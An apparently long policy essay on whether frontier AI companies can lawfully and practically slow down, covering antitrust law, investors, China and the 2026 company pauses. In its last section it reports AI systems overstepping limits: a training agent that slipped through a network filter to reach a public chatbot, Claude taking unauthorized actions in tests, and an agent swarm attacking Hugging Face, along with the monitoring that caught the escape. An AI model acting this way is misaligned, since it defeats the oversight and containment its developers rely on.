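Fear of accidents should make investors more patient. An incident as costly as the one Anthropic described could destroy the company, and a pension fund with shares in hundreds of businesses would also suffer from the damage to the others. But shareholders can lose no more than they invested. If a company worth $1.4 trillion caused $5 trillion of harm, its owners would lose at most $1.4 trillion and other people would bear the rest. Investors therefore have reason to pay for some caution, but less than the public would want.

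Zuckerberg can outvote every other shareholder in Meta, so they could neither stop him from halting a training run nor force him to halt one. At Anthropic, the founders' voting share, the company's cash and the market's reaction all make it hard to believe that investors would forbid a delay of several weeks. OpenAI has a better case that investors limit its ability to slow down, because it needs outside money to cover its losses. If its funding contracts contain launch dates or growth targets, it could publish those terms so that outsiders can judge how much time they leave.

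## Check whether rivals may lawfully agree to slow down

Even if investors allow a slowdown, competition law (antitrust law in the US) may be an obstacle for a company that will slow down only if its rivals do too. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US statute, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". That prohibition can cover an agreement among competitors to release better models later or develop them more slowly, even if every party wants to prevent a catastrophe.

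Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield gave an early and detailed account of the problem in *AI & Antitrust* (2021). They examined fourteen forms of possible cooperation between AI companies and looked for ways to reconcile each with competition law, focusing mostly on European law. They also warned that companies might avoid useful cooperation merely because they believed it was illegal.

### Condemned outright or weighed for its effects

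American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, meaning they condemn them without considering any justification. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks a formal pause agreement risks being judged illegal per se, because rivals would be agreeing to limit what they produce.

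The Supreme Court wrote in NCAA v. Board of Regents (1984) that courts ordinarily condemn price-fixing and output limits because "the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high". It still applied the rule of reason to the college sports association, because teams can't play each other without agreeing on some rules, but it found the association's limits on televised games illegal. AI companies can build models without each other's help, so they would struggle to claim the same exception. A better argument is that courts normally reserve outright condemnation for kinds of agreement they know well, and they have no experience of pauses in AI development.

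AI companies can't defend an agreement to slow down simply by arguing that racing is dangerous. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". AI companies would have to show that their agreement improves what customers buy, for instance because a month of testing produces a more reliable model. That is a harder case to make when the agreement is meant to prevent a catastrophe, which would mostly hurt people who aren't customers. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient because the harm would fall mostly on non-customers, but he expects a company's lawyers to worry more about years of litigation.

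A well-designed agreement is also easier to challenge legally. To trust each other, companies need firm commitments, notice of failed tests, verification and a penalty for cheating. Felstead points out that these features prove an agreement exists.

Customers who win an antitrust case can recover three times their loss. Suppose 50 million people pay $20 a month for an AI model, and a court finds that a joint 30-day delay made one month's subscription worth 5 percent less. Each customer would have lost $1, for a total of $50 million, and the companies would owe three times that, or $150 million. OpenAI lost more than five times $150 million every week in the third quarter, so damages for a short delay might be bearable. But business customers could claim far more, and a single company can be liable for the whole sum. State attorneys general can also sue if the federal government decides not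 to.

### When the offer itself is the problem

Section 1 applies only once there is an agreement, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act earlier. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair methods of competition, and the FTC has used it against invitations to collude that nobody accepted. In 2004 the head of Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, told analysts on a conference call that his company would raise its prices and stop pursuing its only rival's customers if the rival responded in kind, and that the price war would resume if it didn't. The FTC treated this as an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled in 2006.

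Anthropic's statement that it would expect to slow down if others verifiably did so has the same form, but there are good reasons to treat it differently. Valassis was talking about prices, while Anthropic was proposing a safety policy in an essay aimed partly at governments, and US law protects people who ask the government to restrict competition. Section 5 cases also usually end in an order to stop, and customers can't sue under that section. The risk is probably small, and a company can reduce it further by announcing what it will do without asking its rivals to reply.

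### The September lawsuit

On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of subscribers across the country. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their claim that the companies agreed, largely on September 12, to slow down, and that the slowdown would make the subscriptions less valuable. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the complaint also traces the coordination to the July petition.

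The plaintiffs will have trouble proving an agreement, because courts do not infer one merely from rivals behaving alike. In his essay, Amodei committed Anthropic only to admitting embedded evaluators, regardless of what its rivals did, and the other leaders promised nothing in their replies that day. Activists can make more use of what the plaintiffs accept. Huamani reports that they do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down for safety. They also accept that companies may ask Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

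### Lawful ways to slow down

The simplest lawful route is for each company to decide for itself whether to slow down. It may watch its rivals and match what they do, as long as it does not arrange this with them. One company could slow down for a few weeks to see who follows, but it could not agree on terms with a rival beforehand.

Companies can also adopt common safety standards. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argues that authorities should ordinarily judge shared standards and safety testing under the rule of reason. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) concluded that joint work between AI companies can benefit consumers if the right procedures are followed. But the Justice Department's position is that sharing information can violate section 1 even without an agreement on prices, according to *Antitrust Agency Insights*, the law firm Arnold & Porter's review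 of early 2026. When OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, they used only publicly released ones. The International Center for Law & Economics cites this as a sign that antitrust worries may keep companies from testing unreleased models together.

A company with a specific plan can request a business review letter, in which the Justice Department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. Just Security notes that the answer often takes months, which is too slow for an urgent danger. A favourable letter would not stop customers or states from suing. In April the department's antitrust chief was open to "creative solutions" but wanted to keep cracking down on unlawful collaborations, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*. The department and the FTC had withdrawn their old guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and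 in February they asked the public what new ones should contain. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, urged them to include safe harbours for work on AI safety, defining conduct that the agencies would not challenge.

Congress could give much stronger protection. In July, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). It would exempt agreements to delay or limit the release, training or development of AI if their only purpose was to reduce certain security risks. These include biological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself in ways that create a substantial risk of such harms. The companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before starting. If sued, the companies would have to prove that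 they had acted in good faith and for that purpose alone. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the risks overall.

The sponsors presented the bill as a defence against Chinese espionage in a press release from the Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), and did not advertise the part about delays. Google's endorsement in the release welcomed clear rules for sharing threat intelligence and working on standards, but did not mention slowing down. The companies' notice to the Justice Department would also be exempt from public disclosure, so activists and the wider public might never learn the terms of an agreement unless the companies announced it.

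A House version offered in June, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), gives companies less certainty. It covers exchanges of information to coordinate a delay but does not expressly mention agreements. Companies would also lose the exemption if the Attorney General or the FTC determined that they were not acting in good faith. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill.

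The safest route is a government rule. If a statute required every frontier developer to stop at a certain level of capability, Felstead argues, the companies would be obeying the law, not conspiring. A Senate draft described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) would partly do this, though it would also override state AI laws. The White House accord is voluntary, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), so it does not have the same effect.

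### Three agreements compared

Activists might ask the American companies to agree on common tests, a delay before each release, or a limit on research. Courts would treat these agreements very differently.

| Agreement | Effect on competition | Likely treatment in the US | Safer way to do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All run the same safety tests | Small, if each company decides what to do about the results | Rule of reason, probably lawful | Use an open standards body and keep release plans private |
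| All delay each release by 30 days | Customers wait longer for every new model | Serious risk of outright condemnation | Each company sets its own delay, or a law requires one |
| All cap the computing power used for AI research | Every company's models improve more slowly | Serious risk, though perhaps under the rule of reason | Obtain an exemption or a law first |

Shared tests carry more legal risk if a failed test automatically triggers a pause. Felstead discusses a scheme in which each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. He considers this more defensible than a direct agreement between the companies. But one company's failed test would still stop another company's work, so a court might treat the separate contracts as an agreement between the companies.

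A 30-day delay is easier to defend if outside testers need 30 days to examine each model. If the companies would wait 30 days regardless of what the testers needed, the delay would look like simply a limit on output.

The research cap would not keep any finished product from customers and is unlike the agreements courts usually see, which might help the companies get a hearing under the rule of reason. They would then have to defend an agreement meant solely to slow innovation, which they could enforce only by revealing a lot about their research to each other or to an auditor. Larsen and Dean estimate that a strict cap could slow AI research substantially, whereas a release delay need not slow it at all, so the agreement that would slow AI the most is among the hardest to make lawfully.

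### European law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union expressly prohibits agreements that limit or control "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission enforced this by fining Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million, although they had not fixed any prices. They had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. AI companies that agreed to cap research would be holding back a hazard rather than a safeguard, but they would still be limiting technical development.

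European law lets companies try to justify any restriction on competition, even one that US courts would condemn outright. They must show that the restriction improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that it goes no further than necessary, and that it leaves real competition in place. AI companies would have to argue that slower development leads to better technology, which they could do if it produced a safer model. They would have to judge for themselves whether their agreement meets these conditions and defend that judgment later. An American exemption would not protect them in Europe.

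### A real bar or a convenient one?

Critics suspect that the companies want the exemption for its own sake. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration dismissed the companies' bid for a broad exemption as "moat-digging", or protecting themselves from competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller is less suspicious but thinks that companies already have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

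*OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked Congress whether a coordinated slowdown could break the law, which gives critics some support. Yet Altman wrote that OpenAI did not believe it needed to wait for an exemption or legislation before it began giving the public confidence in its safety.

The legal risk is real, though. ProMarket warns that even a coalition to share security information risks violating section 1, and subscribers sued in September over an essay and replies that committed no company to slowing down. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published antitrust experts' views on a coordinated slowdown. Most opposed an exemption, and one said industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. But many wanted official guidance, possibly through business review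 letters. Such guidance would reassure companies about federal enforcement, though subscribers could still sue.

Amodei wrote that only some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging", and asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. The companies have a sound legal reason not to agree to a joint delay or a cap on research without an exemption or a law that allows it. They have a much weaker reason to refuse common tests, and competition law does not stop any of them from slowing down alone. A company that blames the law for its inaction could send the Justice Department a specific plan to find out whether it would object, and could publicly support the Senate bill's clause on delays.

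## Weigh the argument that China would not slow down

Even if Congress let American companies agree to slow down, the agreement would not bind their Chinese competitors. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on September 8, 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, nothing else would matter.

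After Amodei's essay appeared on September 12, other leading Republicans made the same argument. President Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the country would lose its edge under a moratorium, Qi (2026) reported in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. David Sacks had already warned that adversaries would catch up. Kamala Harris, Trump's opponent in 2024, wanted federal oversight and international agreements instead, according to Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War* (2026).

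If every American developer stopped for two years with the government's approval, Chinese developers would keep going and would probably have the best models well before the two years were up. If AI was by then doing most AI research, their lead might grow too quickly for anyone to catch up. The dangerous systems would still be built, somewhat later, by companies that answer to an authoritarian government. Amodei accepts much of this. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology, he said it was "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down.

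Yet he and Bessent draw different conclusions from it. Amodei's rule is that democracies can slow down by as much as they lead, and Trump says that the United States leads. China's refusal to slow would therefore limit how long an American slowdown could last, but would rule one out only if the United States had no lead.

The argument works only if Chinese developers are racing for the same thing as American ones and are unwilling to slow down if the Americans do. They must also be able to pass the Americans before the slowdown ends, and coming second must be worse than the danger of going fast.

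### Are Chinese developers racing for the same thing?

The heads of leading Chinese AI companies say they are trying to build artificial general intelligence. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that this was the company's goal. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that general intelligence was only the beginning, and that the goal was a superintelligence able to improve itself.

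The Chinese government's priorities look different. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mostly about getting AI into factories, hospitals and public services. It aims for more than 70 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and sets no date for superintelligence. Bauschard (2026) points out in *The Race to What?* that the United States could have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China has AI working in more factories, vehicles and schools. If Beijing cares most about adoption, an American slowdown at the frontier wouldn't give it what it wants.

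Still, a government that wants AI used everywhere has strong reason to support companies that build better models. The claim that China would not slow down seems right about its companies but less certain about its government, which would have to agree to any limit.

### Would they carry on if American companies slowed?

Beijing reacted badly to the September calls. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He called for the "open and inclusive development" of AI, not for less of it. An editorial in the state-backed Global Times described Amodei's essay as a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China, as The Straits Times reported in *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).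 The newspaper's subsequent investigation, *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026), observed that the same companies were still speeding up on computing power, new models and preparations to sell shares.

But Amodei did not offer China a mutual slowdown on equal terms. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that his essay also asked Washington to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad. He predicted that these measures would significantly widen America's lead over the next three to five years. In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), Chinese technology commentator Xiang Ligang called this contradictory, since Amodei also admits that pacing AI globally will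 require China's cooperation.

Xiang has a point, because hardly any government would welcome a plan designed to keep its country behind. Beijing's anger is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to a better offer. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) likewise expects China to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

China's rules suggest that its government pays some attention to AI risk, but they do little to slow development. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow national rules, and many must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules exempt models that a company does not offer to the public, so a Chinese developer can use an unreleased model to build the next one, just as an American developer can. A government framework on AI safety warns that people could lose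 control of AI, but it is not binding.

Chinese companies have made safety promises too. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed the commitments that governments brokered at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The signatories agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that they would set themselves. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed domestic safety commitments. These promises are about as easy to escape as the American ones, but they show that Chinese developers are familiar with the idea of slowing down for safety.

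Beijing has proposed international institutions for AI but not a slower pace of development. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 objected to exclusive groups that hold back other countries' development, and in July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. China has accepted limits on particular uses of AI. In November 2024, for example, Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

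China would therefore probably carry on if America slowed down and asked nothing in return. Nobody has tested a reciprocal offer. Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, thinks that China must first become properly scared of the technology. Amodei similarly told ChinaTalk that, without very strong evidence of danger, both countries had strong reasons to continue. If that evidence emerged, China might come to prefer mutual restraint out of self-interest.

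### Could they pass the leader in time?

Small safety measures would hardly affect the race with China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on a widely read blog, says America has about ten times as much computing power as China and estimates that safety advocates' concrete demands would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 percent. If America lost 2 percent of its computing power, it would still have 9.8 times as much as China. The post adds that most people who want a full pause want a mutual one, and that the campaign group Pause AI asks mainly for a treaty that China would also sign.

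A long halt is different, but its effect depends as much on who halts as on how long they halt. Suppose the leading American company is two months ahead of the next American company, three months ahead of a third, and nine months ahead of the best Chinese developer. That fits Amodei's estimate that American companies are 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Suppose too that everyone who keeps working progresses at the same speed and nobody copies anyone else's work.

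| Who stops | American lead after 6 months | American lead after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 9 months | 9 months |
| The leading company | 7 months | 7 months |
| The leading company and the next one | 6 months | 6 months |
| All three | 3 months | None, China is 3 months ahead |

If the leader stops alone, an American rival overtakes it within two months, but the US lead over China never falls below seven months. China takes the lead only if all the American companies stop for more than nine months. The China argument therefore applies to national slowdowns and has very little force against a pause by a single company, even though that is where companies most often use it. A company that fears losing to OpenAI or Google has a different objection and should not use Bessent's argument about China to make it.

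### Is second place worse than the danger of speed?

Amodei gives two reasons to fear a Chinese lead. He writes that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would run the risk that a model pursues goals its makers did not intend, an alignment risk that American companies are "carefully preventing". If those projects avoided that problem, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

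The first reason assumes that American companies know how to prevent the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. American developers may still be safer than Chinese ones, but the attack on Hugging Face makes it hard to assume they are much safer.

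Bauschard disputes the second reason. He argues that a better model does not produce drones by itself, since people still have to find the minerals, build the factories and train the engineers. He also sees a contradiction in warning that AI could escape human control while assuming that China could control its own. But he concedes that some gaps would be serious, such as a Chinese ability to launch cyberattacks that American systems could neither detect nor stop, which China could do without building drone factories.

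An example with invented numbers illustrates how much the answer matters. Suppose a national slowdown would cut the chance of catastrophe from 15 to 10 percent, counting accidents in both countries, but raise the chance of a Chinese lead by 20 percentage points. The slowdown would be worth it if a Chinese lead would be less than a quarter as bad as the catastrophe. If the slowdown raised the chance of a Chinese lead by only 5 points, it would be worth it as long as a Chinese lead would be less bad than the catastrophe.

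When Bessent says that nothing else would matter, he puts a Chinese lead at or near the top of that scale. The catastrophe Hubinger describes would kill everyone, including everyone in China. Chinese experts interviewed in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) said that winning the race would not protect the winner from AI's risks. Someone who thinks that catastrophe is very unlikely can still side with Bessent, but then the disagreement is about how dangerous AI is and has little to do with China.

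### Export controls as a way to gain time

Amodei's rule treats the lead as a fixed limit on how much progress American developers can give up, but measures that slow China down would raise that limit. Suppose American developers have a nine-month lead and drop to half their usual speed. If Chinese developers progress at the usual American speed, the lead lasts 18 months and the Americans give up nine months of progress, the most the rule allows. If export controls held Chinese developers to three-quarters of that speed, the lead would last 36 months and the Americans could give up 18. If the controls held them to half that speed, the lead would never run out.

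Anthropic has long made this case. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, it called computing power the most important ingredient of frontier models and argued that democracies should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips, which supports the idea that the controls hurt Chinese labs.

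But nobody knows whether controls could slow China by a quarter. Chinese companies keep the chips they already own, smugglers supply more, and every restriction gives China another reason to build its own chip industry. Controls may also make Beijing less willing to negotiate. Salib would use trade restrictions as a threat to push China towards a mutual deal. Amodei wants to keep the controls in place while seeking coordination. A threat can win a concession only if the other side believes agreeing will bring relief, so the two approaches could conflict when China asks for chips in return.

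The administration had not gained all the time it could from chip controls. It tightened its limits on advanced AI chips just before Trump met Xi in November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), but it could presumably have done so in September, when Bessent said that pausing was impossible.

Better security against model theft is the one way a company can lengthen the US lead over China without relying on either government. Export controls, by contrast, require government action.

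### What Trump and Xi agreed

Shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in late September, Bessent said that the United States was open to discussing shared risks, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*. The visit's main result on AI was a hotline for AI incidents, which both governments confirmed, according to Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026). The two sides also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications as well, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

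Neither the US nor China committed to slowing AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In a speech on November 10, Bessent said he expected the US-China dialogue to cover how to test advanced models before release and keep human judgement in command.

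Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, BigGo Finance reported. Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That goes further than Xi's 2024 understanding with Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons. The leaders had planned a fourth meeting in the United States before the end of the year.

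The hotline could keep an accident from turning into a confrontation. If a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face broke into Chinese servers, officials in Beijing might take it for an American attack, and a call could correct the mistake. The hotline does not limit what either country builds, but regular reports of serious incidents would give both governments some of the same evidence of danger, which Smith thinks China lacks.

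### Pause first, or bargain first?

The AI Futures Project wants to reverse Bessent's order of events. Lifland would have the United States pause AI R&D as soon as possible, both to buy time and to show China it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing, and would look for ways to slow China down.

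A pause would be a convincing signal because a country that only wanted to stay ahead would not give up part of its lead. The loss would also be limited, since a two-month pause would use less than a quarter of a nine-month lead. A pause would test China's intentions better than asking whether China will move first, a question Bessent has so far treated as settled.

The obvious objection is that China could take advantage of an American pause without slowing down itself. It would gain ground as long as talks continued, so it would have a reason to prolong them. A fixed end date would help, because China would then have to agree to something to get a longer pause. The pause might also fail as a signal if it came with tighter chip controls, since Beijing could read the whole package as containment, as it did in September.

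Amodei opposes a pause partly because, as he wrote in November, "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Lifland replies that if making AI safe takes as many years as he expects, the United States will probably need an agreement with China whether it slows down first or not. If Amodei is right that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, the US lead and some well-enforced controls might be enough. Who is right about pausing first therefore depends more on how long alignment research will take than on what China would do.

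### Can talk of a race create one?

Some critics think the China argument helps bring about what it predicts. American leaders say they must win, so Chinese leaders conclude that America wants an overwhelming advantage and push their own developers harder. American leaders then cite that effort as proof. Bauschard describes a worse possibility from a 2025 FP Analytics report. If Beijing believed American companies were close to artificial general intelligence, it might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American projects before the advantage became permanent. A large American lead could therefore make conflict more likely, although Amodei treats such a lead as a source of safety.

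Some evidence supports the first half of this cycle. Chinese state media quoted Amodei's and Bessent's remarks at length as proof of hostile intent, and the experts in Qi's article thought that Americans for and against a slowdown shared the aim of containing China. But China's ambitions predate the American speeches of 2026. Its 2017 national plan already aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Gentler language from Washington might make a deal easier to reach, but it would not remove the commercial and military reasons to build better AI.

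### Why a company and a government should weigh it differently

A government can change what China does. It can offer to slow down if China does too, bargain with chips and tariffs, bind all its own companies at once and set up a hotline. Bessent says that the Chinese won't pause, but his own negotiations could change that, and by November he was helping to run a dialogue with them about the risks. A government that doesn't ask China to slow down because it expects a refusal is relying on an untested assumption.

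Anthropic and OpenAI have nothing comparable to offer Beijing. Neither company can lift export controls or promise that its American rivals will stop. If one of them paused, Chinese officials would learn something about that company but almost nothing about American policy. For the companies' executives, China's behaviour is close to fixed, and they are right to say that they cannot change it through negotiation.

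That gives them a good reason to support talks between the governments, but not to refuse a step that only their own company would take, because such a step barely changes the national lead. China's participation is also a poor condition to attach to a company's promise, since the company can do little to bring it about. A company that says China is the obstacle could state how many months the requested step would take off the American lead over China if its American rivals carried on.

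## Compare the promises with what companies have done alone

OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down alone in 2026, in the same months their leaders were saying no company could. How much this undermines their claim depends on what they stopped, what they kept doing, and why they stopped.

### What stopped, and for how long

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability, gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence supported this claim in part. It found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws but showed no clear practical gain in finding them. Nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic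 gave up some sales by waiting. But its own researchers were already using Mythos, so there was no reason to expect the restriction to slow their work on later models. The restriction also kept Mythos away from competitors who might have used its outputs to train their own models.

OpenAI went further and halted training. On August 7 it said it could not rule out that Astra, which it had not yet released, had "critical" cyber capabilities, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. OpenAI explained that a model at that level can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a broad goal. On August 18 the company announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It then resumed smaller-scale training and evaluation but kept its largest planned run on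 hold, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

Research continued after OpenAI's August restrictions, with other models taking up most of the computing capacity they freed. The company released Astra on September 3, 27 days after saying it would slow the model down. According to Curi and colleagues, OpenAI revealed five days after the release that a more powerful, unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

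Anthropic first responded to the August pause by saying that it did not need one because its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for it, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than two weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had paused parts of its own work after incidents during cybersecurity tests, and had already resumed most of it. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, adds that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers into security and reliability teams and froze the configuration of some of its reinforcement learning environments.

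OpenAI's second pause was broader. On September 20 an agent in training, which was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. ChatGPT and the service for outside developers kept running. OpenAI's monitoring had raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a human reviewer received it three minutes later, so the network restrictions failed but the monitoring worked.

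The pause ended on October 1, eleven days after the incident. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the controls the company now uses. Frontier training has no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

On November 30, Anthropic announced more than the six-week delay to pretraining and the 14-day waiting period. According to Nolan, the company had already moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models), to work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general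 release of new advanced models.

The staff transfers drew less attention than the delay but may slow Anthropic more. A delayed pretraining run can start at full size in January, while a team that has lost some of its best people will be slower while they are away. Outsiders can't easily check whether the transfers are slowing Anthropic, because a researcher who moves to "alignment" may still do work that makes models more capable, and Anthropic can hire replacements.

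The announced halts lasted two weeks, eleven days and, if Anthropic keeps to its plan, about six weeks, not counting the large run that OpenAI held back for longer. Both companies also kept control over when to restart, and nobody outside them could have ordered a longer halt. OpenAI said in September that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and Anthropic says it will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its own progress by January.

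### Did rivals gain?

Any gain rivals made from OpenAI's two pauses was too small to see. The pauses totaled 25 days. The top score on Epoch AI's general index has been rising by about one and a half points a month, so even a complete stop at OpenAI for those 25 days would have put it only about 1.2 points behind. A single release can raise a company's score by several times that much. Astra, which came out between the two pauses, still shared first place in October.

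Rivals released strong models soon afterwards. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners on September 30, while OpenAI's most capable models were still on hold. In November, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored five points above Astra. But Google must have done most of the work on Argon before September 20, and Anthropic would probably have released Fable 5.2 anyway. OpenAI's revenue also barely grew in October and November. The pauses may have contributed by delaying later products, though customers kept access to the products they were paying for.

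Holding back Mythos did not obviously hurt Anthropic's business, since its revenue kept growing quickly. The effect of its pretraining delay won't be visible until the next model comes out. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post thought OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own safety problems in the autumn. If so, Anthropic's delay may only have restored the previous gap between them.

### What set each step off

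Accidents and alarming test results explain the steps better than protest does, but the evidence is not equally good for all of them.

| Step | Reason the company gave | Most likely trigger | How certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricts Mythos, April | Its hacking ability | Test results | Fairly certain |
| OpenAI pauses some training, August | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's test results | Both | Fairly certain, though their relative weight is unclear |
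| Anthropic pauses some work, summer | Its own incidents during tests | Accidents | Fairly certain |
| OpenAI pauses its most capable models, September | A gap in its internet restrictions | An accident | Fairly certain for the first run, less so for the wider pause |
| Anthropic delays pretraining and moves staff, November | A higher standard of security and alignment | Unknown | Outsiders cannot tell |

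OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* named both triggers for the August pause. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", which is believable for Astra, since that model had no part in the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had committed the company to pausing development if a model reached the critical threshold. OpenAI therefore acted on a written promise that did not depend on what rivals did, six months after Anthropic had dropped its own pledge to pause. OpenAI itself also decided when Astra's safeguards were good enough, and it did so within four weeks.

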